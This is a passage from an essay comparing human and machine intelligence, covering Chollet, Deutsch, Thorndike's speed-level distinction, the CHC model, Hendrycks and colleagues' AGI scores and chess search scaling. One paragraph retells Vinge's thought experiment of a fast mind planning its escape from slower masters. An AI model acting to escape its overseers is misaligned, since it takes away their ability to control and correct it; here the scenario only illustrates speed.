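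He keeps a common scale but uses it to measure learning rather than performance. Under the terms for a fair comparison described earlier, the more intelligent of two systems is the one that needs less experience to reach the same skill, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't beat people on this measure. But he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence, like physical fitness, is general only within limits. People's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would probably all correlate, but even a very fit person couldn't function on the surface of Venus.

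Others doubt that learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls learning efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests that define intelligence as learning efficiency may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, the complexity scientist David Krakauer was more willing than other speakers to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was closer to Chollet, and described insect larvae that perform tasks competently without understanding their purpose.

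Chollet says that his formula isn't the one true definition of intelligence, but his argument that training data or built-in knowledge can produce skill without intelligence doesn't depend on the formula. It requires only that the lookup table be possible and that it be a poor candidate for intelligence.

He has since applied the distinction to language models. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works by memorisation and interpolation. He thought this very useful for automating known tasks, but not for adapting to new ones. He also said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet recirculated the interview in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

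In another post, which Towell quotes without a date in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper limit, not an unbounded quantity like height, so talk of an AI with an IQ of 10,000 is a misconception. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder. He regards speed, working memory and recall as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from tools as well. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, by April 2026 he had also said that a rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a new test built around unfamiliar games, would be real progress towards AGI.

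### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that machines could be a higher kind of mind. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, and he argued roughly as follows.

1. A brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any program that any other computer can.
2. Hardware therefore limits a mind only through speed and memory. A special part of the brain for, say, mathematical insight is no exception, because a device that computed the same signals could do its job.
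3. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. That leaves the possibility that some ideas are beyond people whatever their hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that there are such ideas, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that this amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he thinks no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

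If Deutsch is right, people and AGIs could both, in principle, understand anything that can be explained. In Bostrom's terms, a speed superintelligence is possible, but a quality superintelligence that differs in kind from people is not. The conflict with Bostrom is limited, though, because his definition concerns what people can't do in practice, and Deutsch accepts that a person couldn't solve some route-planning problems in the age of the universe.

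Deutsch makes a separate claim about today's machines. According to a summary in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* of a talk by Deutsch, Deutsch and Siskin, progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and as a computer program AI is the opposite of AGI. This goes further than the first-step fallacy, in which the monkey is at least going up, because Deutsch thinks that better AI can be a move in the wrong direction. He explained why in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with a Dutch research organisation. An AI has to be obedient because it maximises whatever its programmers tell it to, while a creative thinker has to be able to disobey.

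In Deutsch's chess example, a computer considers billions of possibilities and a person a few hundred, but the person tries to understand the position and can later write a book about becoming world champion. Deutsch says the winning program can't write that book because it doesn't know what it has done. His point about writing is dated, since a language model will now write about a chess game on request, but he asks for more than commentary. He told TNO that a program might point to the features of an X-ray that led it to diagnose cancer, but that none so far could propose that there is a new disease and explain how it develops.

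Critics of the universality argument point out that lives and memories are finite. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 8.4 billion words in 80 years. They could never finish an explanation that took 10 billion words and couldn't be shortened, but a reader a thousand times faster would finish it in about five weeks. A big enough difference in quantity therefore limits which theories a person can hold, and it hardly matters to that person that the limit is only one of speed and memory.

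Deutsch would answer that the reader can be upgraded, but Patel doubts this is as easy as it sounds. In one literacy survey, more than a fifth of Americans couldn't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asks whether all of them could have worked out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that with so many people the cause must be software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. Patel finds this hard to square with studies in which identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggests that adoptive parents may respond to some trait of the children that nobody has measured. That is possible, but if Deutsch can always appeal to an unmeasured trait, his theory is hard to test.

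The other main objection is that someone can carry out steps without understanding them. With unlimited paper and patience, a child who has learned a few rules could work through the logic of a computer chip correctly without knowing what the symbols were for. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following instructions. If paper and pencil supply the capacity the person lacks, perhaps the whole arrangement understands, and not the person in it.

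Towell uses this argument against Chollet's version of the claim about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven at a time, and so may never see a pattern that depends on all 500. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of many parts. The example shows that a machine found answers that people with notebooks and supercomputers hadn't, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could ever understand why those answers are right.

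Defenders can say that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. He treats explaining as a further ability, which today's computers lack even though they are universal in the sense that they can run any program. But the mathematics of universal computers covers only running programs, so on this reading it doesn't support his conclusion that people can explain everything that can be explained. That conclusion becomes a separate assumption, which is hard to check because nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can have.

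### What would count against each argument

The charge of a first-step fallacy fails if the same method, pushed further, starts to handle tasks that nobody designed it for. That never happened with chess search, but it did with text prediction, at least for tasks that people can describe in words. Anyone who still makes this charge against language models needs to name a kind of task that they won't be able to handle however far text prediction is pushed.

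Moravec's paradox would stop blocking a single scale if machines could do everything that people can, because the contradiction needs at least one task that only people can do and one that only machines can do. Before then, a single scale would become more plausible if the tasks that are hard for people increasingly matched those that are hard for machines, so that one could predict where a new system would fail from what people find hard. A scale can be useful despite a few reversals, just as teachers still use tests even though pupils sometimes miss an easy question and get a harder one right.

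Top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, reported that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier work it could carry forward, and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is real progress by the standard Chollet gave in April, and it makes his description of language models as a curve fit hard to extend to the newest systems. It doesn't undermine the distinction between skill and learning, which would stop being useful only if high skill and efficient learning always occurred together, in machines as they mostly do in people.

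Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory. He would instead accept a good explanation of why some particular thing is unattainable, like the proofs that certain mathematical propositions are undecidable. His claim about AI is more open to refutation. He said that only an AGI could have had the idea for the smartphone when most people thought it wouldn't work. If a system built by steadily improving today's methods produced an idea like that, he could call it an AGI, but he would have to give up his claim that progress in AI isn't progress towards one.

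## The case for several separate scales

The arguments against a single scale still allow many comparisons. A calculator multiplies faster than a clerk, and the clerk has a better idea of what the customer wants. Both statements are true, and we can make them without deciding which of the two is more intelligent. A middle view holds that all comparisons between people and machines should work this way. It keeps a separate scale for each ability, on which a person and a machine can both have a place, and gives up only the overall ranking, which the separate results don't determine. Kelly went further, concluding from the number of dimensions that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

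The case for several scales needs a reason for treating two abilities as separate, since otherwise anyone who disliked a result could invent another scale. The strongest reason comes from research on people. Psychologists were distinguishing speed from level a century ago, before electronic computers existed.

### Altitude, width and speed

In Harper's Monthly Magazine (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a man who was nationally famous as an editor, speaker and executive but had never managed to pass first-year mathematics at college. Thorndike thought such cases were rare because someone who is notably intelligent in one respect is usually above average in others, but he called the correlation far from perfect.

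Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1927) complained in *The Measurement of Intelligence* that the intelligence tests of the day mixed three things in unknown proportions. One person could outscore another by solving harder problems (which they called altitude, or level), more problems of the same difficulty (width), or the same problems faster (speed).

They pictured a mind as a sheet of squared paper. Each square is a task, tasks of equal difficulty share a row, and harder rows are higher up. Their illustration has 20 rows of 16 squares. An examiner shades the squares for tasks the person can't do and writes the time taken in the others. The highest row with an unshaded square shows the person's altitude, the number of unshaded squares in a row shows the width at that level, and the written times show the speed.

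A pocket calculator's sheet would have tiny numbers in a few squares and shading everywhere else. Some of those squares might be high up, because hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. The calculator still couldn't do most of the tasks in lower rows, whereas someone who can jump over a six-foot bar can surely clear a lower one. Thorndike and colleagues warned against assuming even of people that whoever can do a hard task can do most easier ones, because intellectual tasks are so varied and people specialise.

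They first wrote that if two people, A and B, can do the same tasks and A takes less time, A has the better intellect. They then changed "better" to "quicker" to avoid suggesting that an amount of speed is worth some amount of level or width.

Altitude mattered most to them because nothing can replace it. If the best mind available can solve problems only up to the nineteenth row, nobody can solve those in the twentieth. A lack of speed is easier to make up for, for instance by hiring more people. They remarked that nobody asks how quickly Milton could write doggerel, and that a visitor from Mars clever enough to learn how to prevent war would be cheap at a million dollars a day.

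Thorndike and colleagues defended time limits on intelligence tests on practical grounds. They argued that people who can do harder things than others can generally also do the easier things faster, so giving speed a moderate weight doesn't spoil the test and may even yield more information from an hour of testing. This defence rests entirely on a correlation among people, so it doesn't justify treating a calculator's speed as a sign of its level.

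### Sixteen broad abilities

Later psychologists used test results to decide how many abilities to separate. They gave many tests to many people and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining a large table of correlations with a few underlying variables. Suppose people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. The analysis would then put vocabulary and history under one factor and shape rotation under another.

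The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model grew out of about a century of such work. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It has a general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and quantitative knowledge. Three of the 16 concern speed: cognitive processing speed, decision speed or reaction time, and psychomotor speed (the speed of body movements).

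The model separates speed from reasoning and distinguishes several kinds of speed. Someone can be quick to check a column of figures but slow to press a button, or the reverse.

The model needs the 16 abilities below the general factor because that factor doesn't explain all the correlations between tests. Defenders of a single scale can still cite the general factor as evidence, since it reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the rest. But the method can only identify abilities that vary together among the people who took the tests, so it couldn't reveal whether the abilities of another creature or a machine were grouped differently.

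### Quick people and hard problems

Two traits can be separate and still be correlated, as height and weight are. People have long suspected that quick reactions and good reasoning are correlated too. Researchers test this with tasks so simple that anyone could solve them given enough time, which is the classical definition of a speed task according to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*. They compare people's times on these tasks with their scores on harder tests.

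The largest collection of such results is Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review, *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, which pooled 172 studies with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster. Some later researchers call the link strong and others call it moderate. "Moderate" seems to describe the individual results below better.

The link between reaction time and reasoning scores might be an effect of time limits, because people who work quickly get to more of the questions. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* examined this with the Hick task, in which people press the button that matches a signal, and the number of possible signals varies. Reaction times had a correlation of −0.42 with scores on a timed reasoning test, meaning that people with shorter times tended to score higher. When the researchers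 used a statistical model to separate out the effect of the time limit, the correlation fell only to −0.32, so the limit explains a small part of the link. But squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one variable that the other accounts for. Reaction time accounted for 18% of the differences in reasoning scores before the adjustment and 10% after it, so most of the differences were unrelated to reaction time.

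If speed produced intelligence, making people faster should raise their intelligence test scores. But people who practise speed tasks get faster at them without improving on tasks they haven't practised. This result isn't conclusive, because someone who has been quick since childhood may have learned more than a course of practice can make up for.

There are other possible explanations for the correlation between speed and reasoning. Some psychologists think that working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, is the basis of good reasoning. Others reply that speed helps working memory, because people have to refresh what they are holding in mind before it fades. The cause might also be physical health, which could help both speed and reasoning. Reaction time predicts death better than blood pressure does, which suggests that it partly measures how well the whole body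 is working.

The study most relevant to Thorndike's distinction, Schirner, Deco and Ritter's *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023), looked at easy and hard problems separately, using data from 1,176 young adults. The participants had taken two simple speed tests and a reasoning test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles with no time limit. People who scored higher on general intelligence were quicker on the speed tests, as usual, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25, but slower on the puzzles. The number of puzzles solved had a correlation of 0.72 with the typical time taken over a correct answer.

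That could simply be because the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reached puzzles that take anyone longer. To check, Schirner and colleagues compared the times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster on the first 8 puzzles and more slowly on the other 16.

Some doubt remains about the hard puzzles, because in a multiple-choice test a weak solver's correct answer to a very hard question may be a quick guess, which would make strong solvers look slow by comparison. Schirner and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how parts of the brain synchronise, and they simulated the brains of 650 participants to support it. The simulated networks traded speed for accuracy, but across individual people the correlation between simulated synchrony and time spent on puzzles was only 0.13. Schirner and colleagues accept that other mechanisms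 could produce the same data.

Even with these doubts, the result makes it hard to give each person one number for speed. The same people were fast on one row of Thorndike's sheet and slow on another. A strong solver may be slow on a hard puzzle simply because they are still working on it, while a weaker solver has already given up or jumped to an answer.

### A very clever doorbell

The human correlation between reaction speed and reasoning gives wrong predictions when applied to machines. If people take 0.30 seconds on average to press a button after a signal, with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, then a doorbell that rings 0.01 seconds after someone presses it is 5.8 standard deviations faster than the average person. With a correlation of 0.42, the doorbell's predicted reasoning score is 2.4 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 137, or about 138 if the doorbell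 has no delay.

Applying the correlation between speed and reasoning to a doorbell gives a silly conclusion, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the correlation describes how people differ from one another. People have the same kinds of neurons, grow up over a similar number of years and suffer from the same illnesses, so whatever makes one person quicker may also make that person better at reasoning. A doorbell is fast because its wire is short, so its speed is not evidence that it can reason.

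The human studies show that speed and level of ability can diverge even among people, who share one basic design, so nobody should assume that the two go together in machines with a different design. Finding out whether they do in a particular family of AI systems requires measuring those systems. Scores on different AI benchmarks do correlate, but no study of human reaction times could have predicted that.

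### Ten abilities at 10% each

The most thorough attempt to place machines on several human scales is a paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues from October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. McGrew was a co-author, and the list of abilities comes from the CHC model. It excludes physical skills such as movement and touch, leaving ten abilities worth 10% each. An examiner gives the AI tasks adapted from human tests and adds up the points. A total of 100% would count as AGI.

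They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
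| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The right-hand column describes AI as it was in 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. The scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it couldn't recall yesterday's grocery list unless someone had given it a separate place to keep notes.

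Anyone who has watched a chatbot fill a page in seconds may be surprised by the 3% for speed. The ability has ten parts worth 1% each:

- searching a text or image for a target
- comparing two or more things
- reading with full comprehension
- writing or copying text
- basic arithmetic, such as 9 × 10 × 11
- reacting to a single expected signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
- noticing a subtle difference between sights or sounds
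- judging which of two things has more of some quality
- moving a pointer, for example drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds

Both models got their three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. They lost the rest mostly on tasks involving images and audio, which GPT-4 couldn't process and GPT-5 processed slowly. GPT-5 also often took a long time to answer when set to think first. A system can therefore write faster than any typist and still score 3 out of 10 for speed. The CHC model would lead one to expect this because it has several kinds of speed, though Hendrycks and colleagues recombine processing speed and reaction time under one heading.

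Speed also counts outside its own ten points. Six of the ten points for memory retrieval are for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and one of the points for visual processing is for scanning a complex picture quickly and accurately. Speed can therefore help a system on up to 17 points.

The list has an advantage over one that an AI company might write. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives it credit because psychologists chose the abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a new model lacks. The paper also separates the abilities, which came from psychology, from the decisions Hendrycks and colleagues made about how to adapt the tests for machines and how many points each ability was worth.

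### A machine with nothing but speed

A machine that earned all ten points for speed and none for anything else would score 10% overall. So would a machine with perfect general knowledge and no other abilities, or one that earned a tenth of the marks on every ability. These machines have almost nothing in common, but a reader given only the total couldn't tell them apart.

A system that scores 10% has earned a tenth of the points, which doesn't mean it is a tenth as intelligent as an adult. To conclude that, one would have to show that a point for reaction time represents as much intelligence as a point for deduction, and it's hard to imagine what evidence would show this.

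A machine with only speed isn't possible under these rules. Full marks for reading speed require comprehension, full marks for arithmetic require correct answers, and naming the colour of an image quickly requires seeing it. Any machine that earned the ten points for speed would also earn points for the abilities it was using. Speed is always the speed of some activity, which is a good reason to doubt that it can be a component of intelligence in the way that memory might be.

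Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar complaint about a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. The speed adds 9 points to its total, and Reynolds asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that an AI with a total of 90% and no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, but a total made by adding up points doesn't reflect that dependence. An AI with no long-term memory loses only 10 points out of 100, even though a car with no fuel pump can't move.

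Other ways of combining the scores penalize gaps more heavily. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten abilities but proposes replacing the average with a different measure. The simplest rule of this kind multiplies the ten scores together, each as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root. The speed machine's total is then zero, which seems right. But GPT-5's total is also zero, the same as the doorbell's, because its memory score is zero.

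### What happens above the human level

Each ability counts for at most 10%, and an AI gets the full 10% by doing as well as a proficient, well-educated adult, so doing better than that doesn't raise its score. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, so Astra's later success on the hardest FrontierMath problems couldn't have raised its mathematics score above GPT-5's. A calculator that multiplies a million times faster than an accountant gets the same 1% for arithmetic speed as the accountant.

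Without the maximum, the total would be useless. Suppose the score for arithmetic speed rose in proportion to speed, so that a machine twice as fast as an adult got two points. A calculator a million times as fast would then get a million points. The adult's total is 100, so the calculator would score as much as 10,000 adults, and no score for reading, reasoning or memory would noticeably change its total.

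The limit stops an enormous lead in one ability from making up for a gap in another, which suits a test of whether an AI has the full human range. It also means the test can't measure superhuman performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say current systems are far smarter than people on some specific tasks, but in their table an adult with full marks scores at least as high as GPT-5 on every line. This is partly an effect of the limit, since GPT-5 can recall facts from far more subjects than any one adult but gets no credit for the extra ones.

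The definition's ten scales all stop at the human level, so they can show where a machine falls short of people but not how far ahead it is. Measuring its lead requires scales that extend beyond the best human performance, such as the time taken to multiply two numbers, and these scales differ from one ability to the next.

### Whether a weighted total brings back the single scale

Someone who believes in a single scale can reply that, however many abilities there are, we can give each one a weight and add them up. The total puts every person and machine in order, so they would call it a scale of intelligence.

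The ranking on this scale depends on the weights, as it did with the calculator and the clerk. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57%, and an imaginary system that gets half marks for every ability scores 50%. If the weight of storing memories rises from 10% to 25% and the other nine abilities share the remaining 75% equally, GPT-5 falls to 47.5% and the imaginary system stays at 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current AI, so a weight of 25% would be defensible. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say that many other choices are possible.

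Designers of a scale choose which abilities to include before they weight them, and they can cite the same psychological model, CHC, for different choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five areas from CHC and gives half of the total to one of them, the senses and movement. The other half is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Speed is not a separate area, so the speed machine that earned 10% would get nothing for being fast. A system with full marks for all four kinds of reasoning and none for the senses and movement would get 50%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues to two dimensions, neither of which includes visual or auditory processing.

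The weights given to different abilities matter less when comparing people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the general factor summarizes, so someone who is ahead on most tests usually stays ahead whatever the weights. Examiners can therefore disagree about the value of speed without changing many of their decisions. When machines have very uneven abilities, the result depends on how much weight speed is given.

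Some rankings, though, depend little or not at all on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. An imaginary scholar with full marks for everything except speed, and none for speed, would outrank the speed machine unless speed counted for more than half of the total. Someone who favors several scales can accept both results, because the first needs no weights and the second holds for any weights that most people would find reasonable.

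For many practical decisions, the purpose determines how much each ability counts. A hospital that wants to turn recorded conversations into written notes cares about speech recognition, accuracy and speed, and hardly at all about visual puzzles, so it can rank a typist and a program on one scale. A library that needs readers' questions answered would weigh the same abilities differently, and might choose the typist even if the hospital chose the program.

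## Whether faster computation produces better answers

People who disagree about scales can agree that computers work faster than brains, but they disagree about what that speed achieves. If enough speed always led to better answers, a faster calculator would eventually be more capable too, which would put it further along the human scale. Speed would need a separate scale if it only produced the same answers sooner.

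In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) questioned the value of speed alone by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. The dog would have time to try everything it could think of, but there is no reason to expect that to include algebra.

Vinge used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to distinguish two kinds of superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say how, but he thought the difference was profound. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume only the weak kind. The weak and strong kinds roughly match Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence.

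The dog example rests on intuition rather than experiment, and human history suggests that extra time can produce new insight. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a proof. They made progress because they could talk, keep records and build on what others had found. A dog can't do this, so it would know about as much at the start of its thousandth year as at the start of its second. Vinge thought that even a human mind would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years if its capacity never grew.

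A difference in method can also look like a difference in speed. Vinge remarks that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, while natural selection works through real animals living or dying. The speedup comes from using a different method rather than from running natural selection faster.

### Speeding up one side

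Hutter asks whether it is the thinker or its surroundings that runs faster. If both speed up equally, only an outside observer would notice a change. People in a simulated world wouldn't notice that the computer running it had become faster unless they could see the real world. Hutter adds that people there would then seem slower to them, but not dumber.

If a thinker speeds up but its environment does not, it gets less new information per hour of its own time but can think longer about each thing it observes. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what it can work out from a given amount of information.

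Another of Vinge's examples fits this analysis well. He imagines someone locked in a house with a limited connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes ten seconds to reply, the prisoner has about 116 days to plan the next message. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of their own time, but the prisoner would get only about three replies in each of those years. A dog in the same house would have just as long between replies but wouldn't use the time to plan.

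Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the thinker, which then has more information for each decision but less time to consider it. This can also help. Hutter gives the example of someone who would get more done if their very slow colleagues responded faster.

Hutter also considers two programs that give the same output for every input, one faster than the other, and leaves open whether the faster one is more intelligent. One way to approach the question is to imagine watching the faster program in slow motion. If a calculator differed from a clerk only in speed, a patient clerk could follow the slowed calculation and check each step, which is roughly true for multiplication. Slowing down an algebra lecture wouldn't help a dog follow it, because speed isn't what prevents the dog from understanding.

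The distinction between faster and better answers matters for predictions of runaway progress. Hutter quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that starts from computing speeds doubling every two years. If programs running on the computers take over the research, they double the speed after two years and then do the next two years' worth of work in one. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Hutter expects physics to prevent this, but even if it happened, speed would become infinite without the answers necessarily improving. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to find, the programs would play the same perfect games more and more quickly.

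### Too slow to be a mind

Other philosophers have treated speed as part of intelligence. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) calls speed "of the essence". He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. They compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same abilities, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine takes half a second to notice a child in the road and brake, the slow one would take almost six days. Dennett thinks we may therefore call the fast machine a mind and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

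Dennett makes a similar point about intelligent beings in a flat world. Wires in a two-dimensional brain can't cross without meeting, so signals would have to take turns at the crossings. Such a brain could in principle be as richly connected as ours, but it would be much slower. Dennett concludes that nothing flat could produce the quick, intelligent behaviour of an ordinary person.

Dennett and Hutter agree on more than it seems. Dennett says that only relative speed matters. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. They mostly disagree about whether "intelligence" should cover the ability to keep up. Including it is more natural for an animal, which always faces deadlines, than for a mathematician. In a game of chess by post with no time limit, the beer cans would make the same moves as a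 faster computer running the same program.

Dennett's argument sets a minimum speed but doesn't show that more speed is always better. He mentions weather forecasting, where a simulation is useless if the weather arrives first. Suppose a forecast for this time tomorrow takes 30 hours to compute. A computer three times as fast finishes in 10 hours and gives 14 hours' warning. One a million times as fast finishes in a tenth of a second and gives almost 24 hours' warning. The threefold speedup makes the forecast useful, and any further speedup adds at most 10 hours' warning. The forecast is the same in all three cases. A forecaster could instead use the extra speed to run a more detailed simulation, but then the benefit depends on how much computation each improvement takes.

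### What a million times faster buys

Some problems need only a little more work as they get bigger, and others need vastly more. Suppose one machine can carry out a million steps in the time available, and a new one can carry out a million times as many. The table shows the largest problem each could finish, with the last three rows rounded.

| Steps needed for size n | Example | Old machine | New machine |
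|---|---|---|---|
| n | finding a name in an unsorted list | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| n² | comparing every item on a list with every item | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | trying every setting of n on-off switches | 20 | 40 |
| 35ⁿ | looking n half-moves ahead in chess | 4 | 8 |
| 35^(n/2) | the same, with ideal pruning | 8 | 16 |

A machine that is a million times faster can process a list a million times as long in the same time if the work grows in proportion to the list's length, but only a thousand times as long if the work grows with the square of the length. If the task is to open a lock by trying every setting of its on-off switches, the faster machine can handle only 20 more switches, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings and 20 doublings make about a million. If it could try every setting of a 40-switch lock in an hour, a 100-switch lock would take it roughly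 ten thousand times the age of the universe.

A chess position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every move has about 35 positions to consider after one half-move (one player's turn), 1,225 after two and about 1.5 million after four. Making the program a million times faster lets it look only about four half-moves further ahead in the same time, or two moves by each side.

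Chess programs do better by skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, which cuts off any branch that is provably worse than one the program has already found. Suppose a program knows it can keep the game level by moving its knight. It then considers moving its bishop, and the first reply it examines lets the opponent capture its queen for nothing. The bishop move is already worse than the knight move, so the program needn't look at the other replies. If it happens to examine moves in the best order, it has to look at only about the square root of the full number of positions. That doubles the depth it can reach, and a millionfold speed-up then adds about eight half-moves instead of four.

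Small gains in search depth can greatly improve results, even when a problem grows exponentially and cannot be searched completely. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player has a rating of around 1,500, and one experimenter found that each extra half-move of search added about 200 points. At that rate, eight extra half-moves would add 1,600 points, raising an average club player's rating to 3,100, well above Kasparov's record of 2,851.

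A better method can speed up a computation as much as a faster machine can. One way to check a list of a million names for duplicates is to compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Another is to sort the list alphabetically, which takes around 20 million, and then look for matching neighbours. The second method is about 25,000 times as fast on the same machine. Both methods give the same answer, so the two programs again differ only in speed, though here the difference is due to a person's idea for a better method.

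### Chess strength and thinking time

Chess programs have improved with computing power at close to the rate a simple estimate predicts. With ideal pruning, a program running ten times as fast can search about 1.3 half-moves deeper. The team that built Deep Blue assumed when planning its hardware that each extra half-move would add 200 rating points, which makes a tenfold speed-up worth about 260. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces programs from 1957 to 2019, from novice level to a rating of 3,547, and finds that ten times as much computing power went with about 242 more points.

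The agreement is partly luck, because no real program prunes ideally. The historical figure also can't be used to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs, since programmers had new ideas in the same years they got new machines. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, but we would expect that if computers and programs improved together.

One can avoid the problem by keeping the program fixed and changing only how much it searches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) did this with a neural network trained on games against itself. With no search, the network had a rating of 1,658 on the benchmark. With 100,000 searches per move, each of which examines one more line of play, its rating was 3,251. Those searches took an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card.

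The gains shrank as the number of searches grew. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points, so the player with ten times as many searches would be expected to score about 69% against the other. This may be partly due to how the program ran. To keep the graphics card busy, it examined sixteen positions at once in its deepest searches and four at once in the next deepest, so it had less information when choosing each position to examine.

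A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, had a rating of 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. The large network was rated above 3,100 with 10,000 searches. So a tenfold advantage in searches didn't make up for the smaller network's weaker judgement, and another tenfold increase wouldn't have either if it had added the same 176 points.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

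The best-known chess contest between speed and judgement had a clear winner, but by a smaller margin than people often suppose. The 2016 version of Stockfish was the strongest program of the traditional type. It examined an enormous number of positions and scored them with a formula that experts had designed and tuned, adding up points for features such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

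AlphaZero had no such formula. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates the probability of each possible move and how the game will end. The search uses these estimates to decide what to look at next, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that it hasn't examined much yet. The program starts with only the rules and random play, and trains by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict both the result and the moves that the search ranked highest, which improves later searches.

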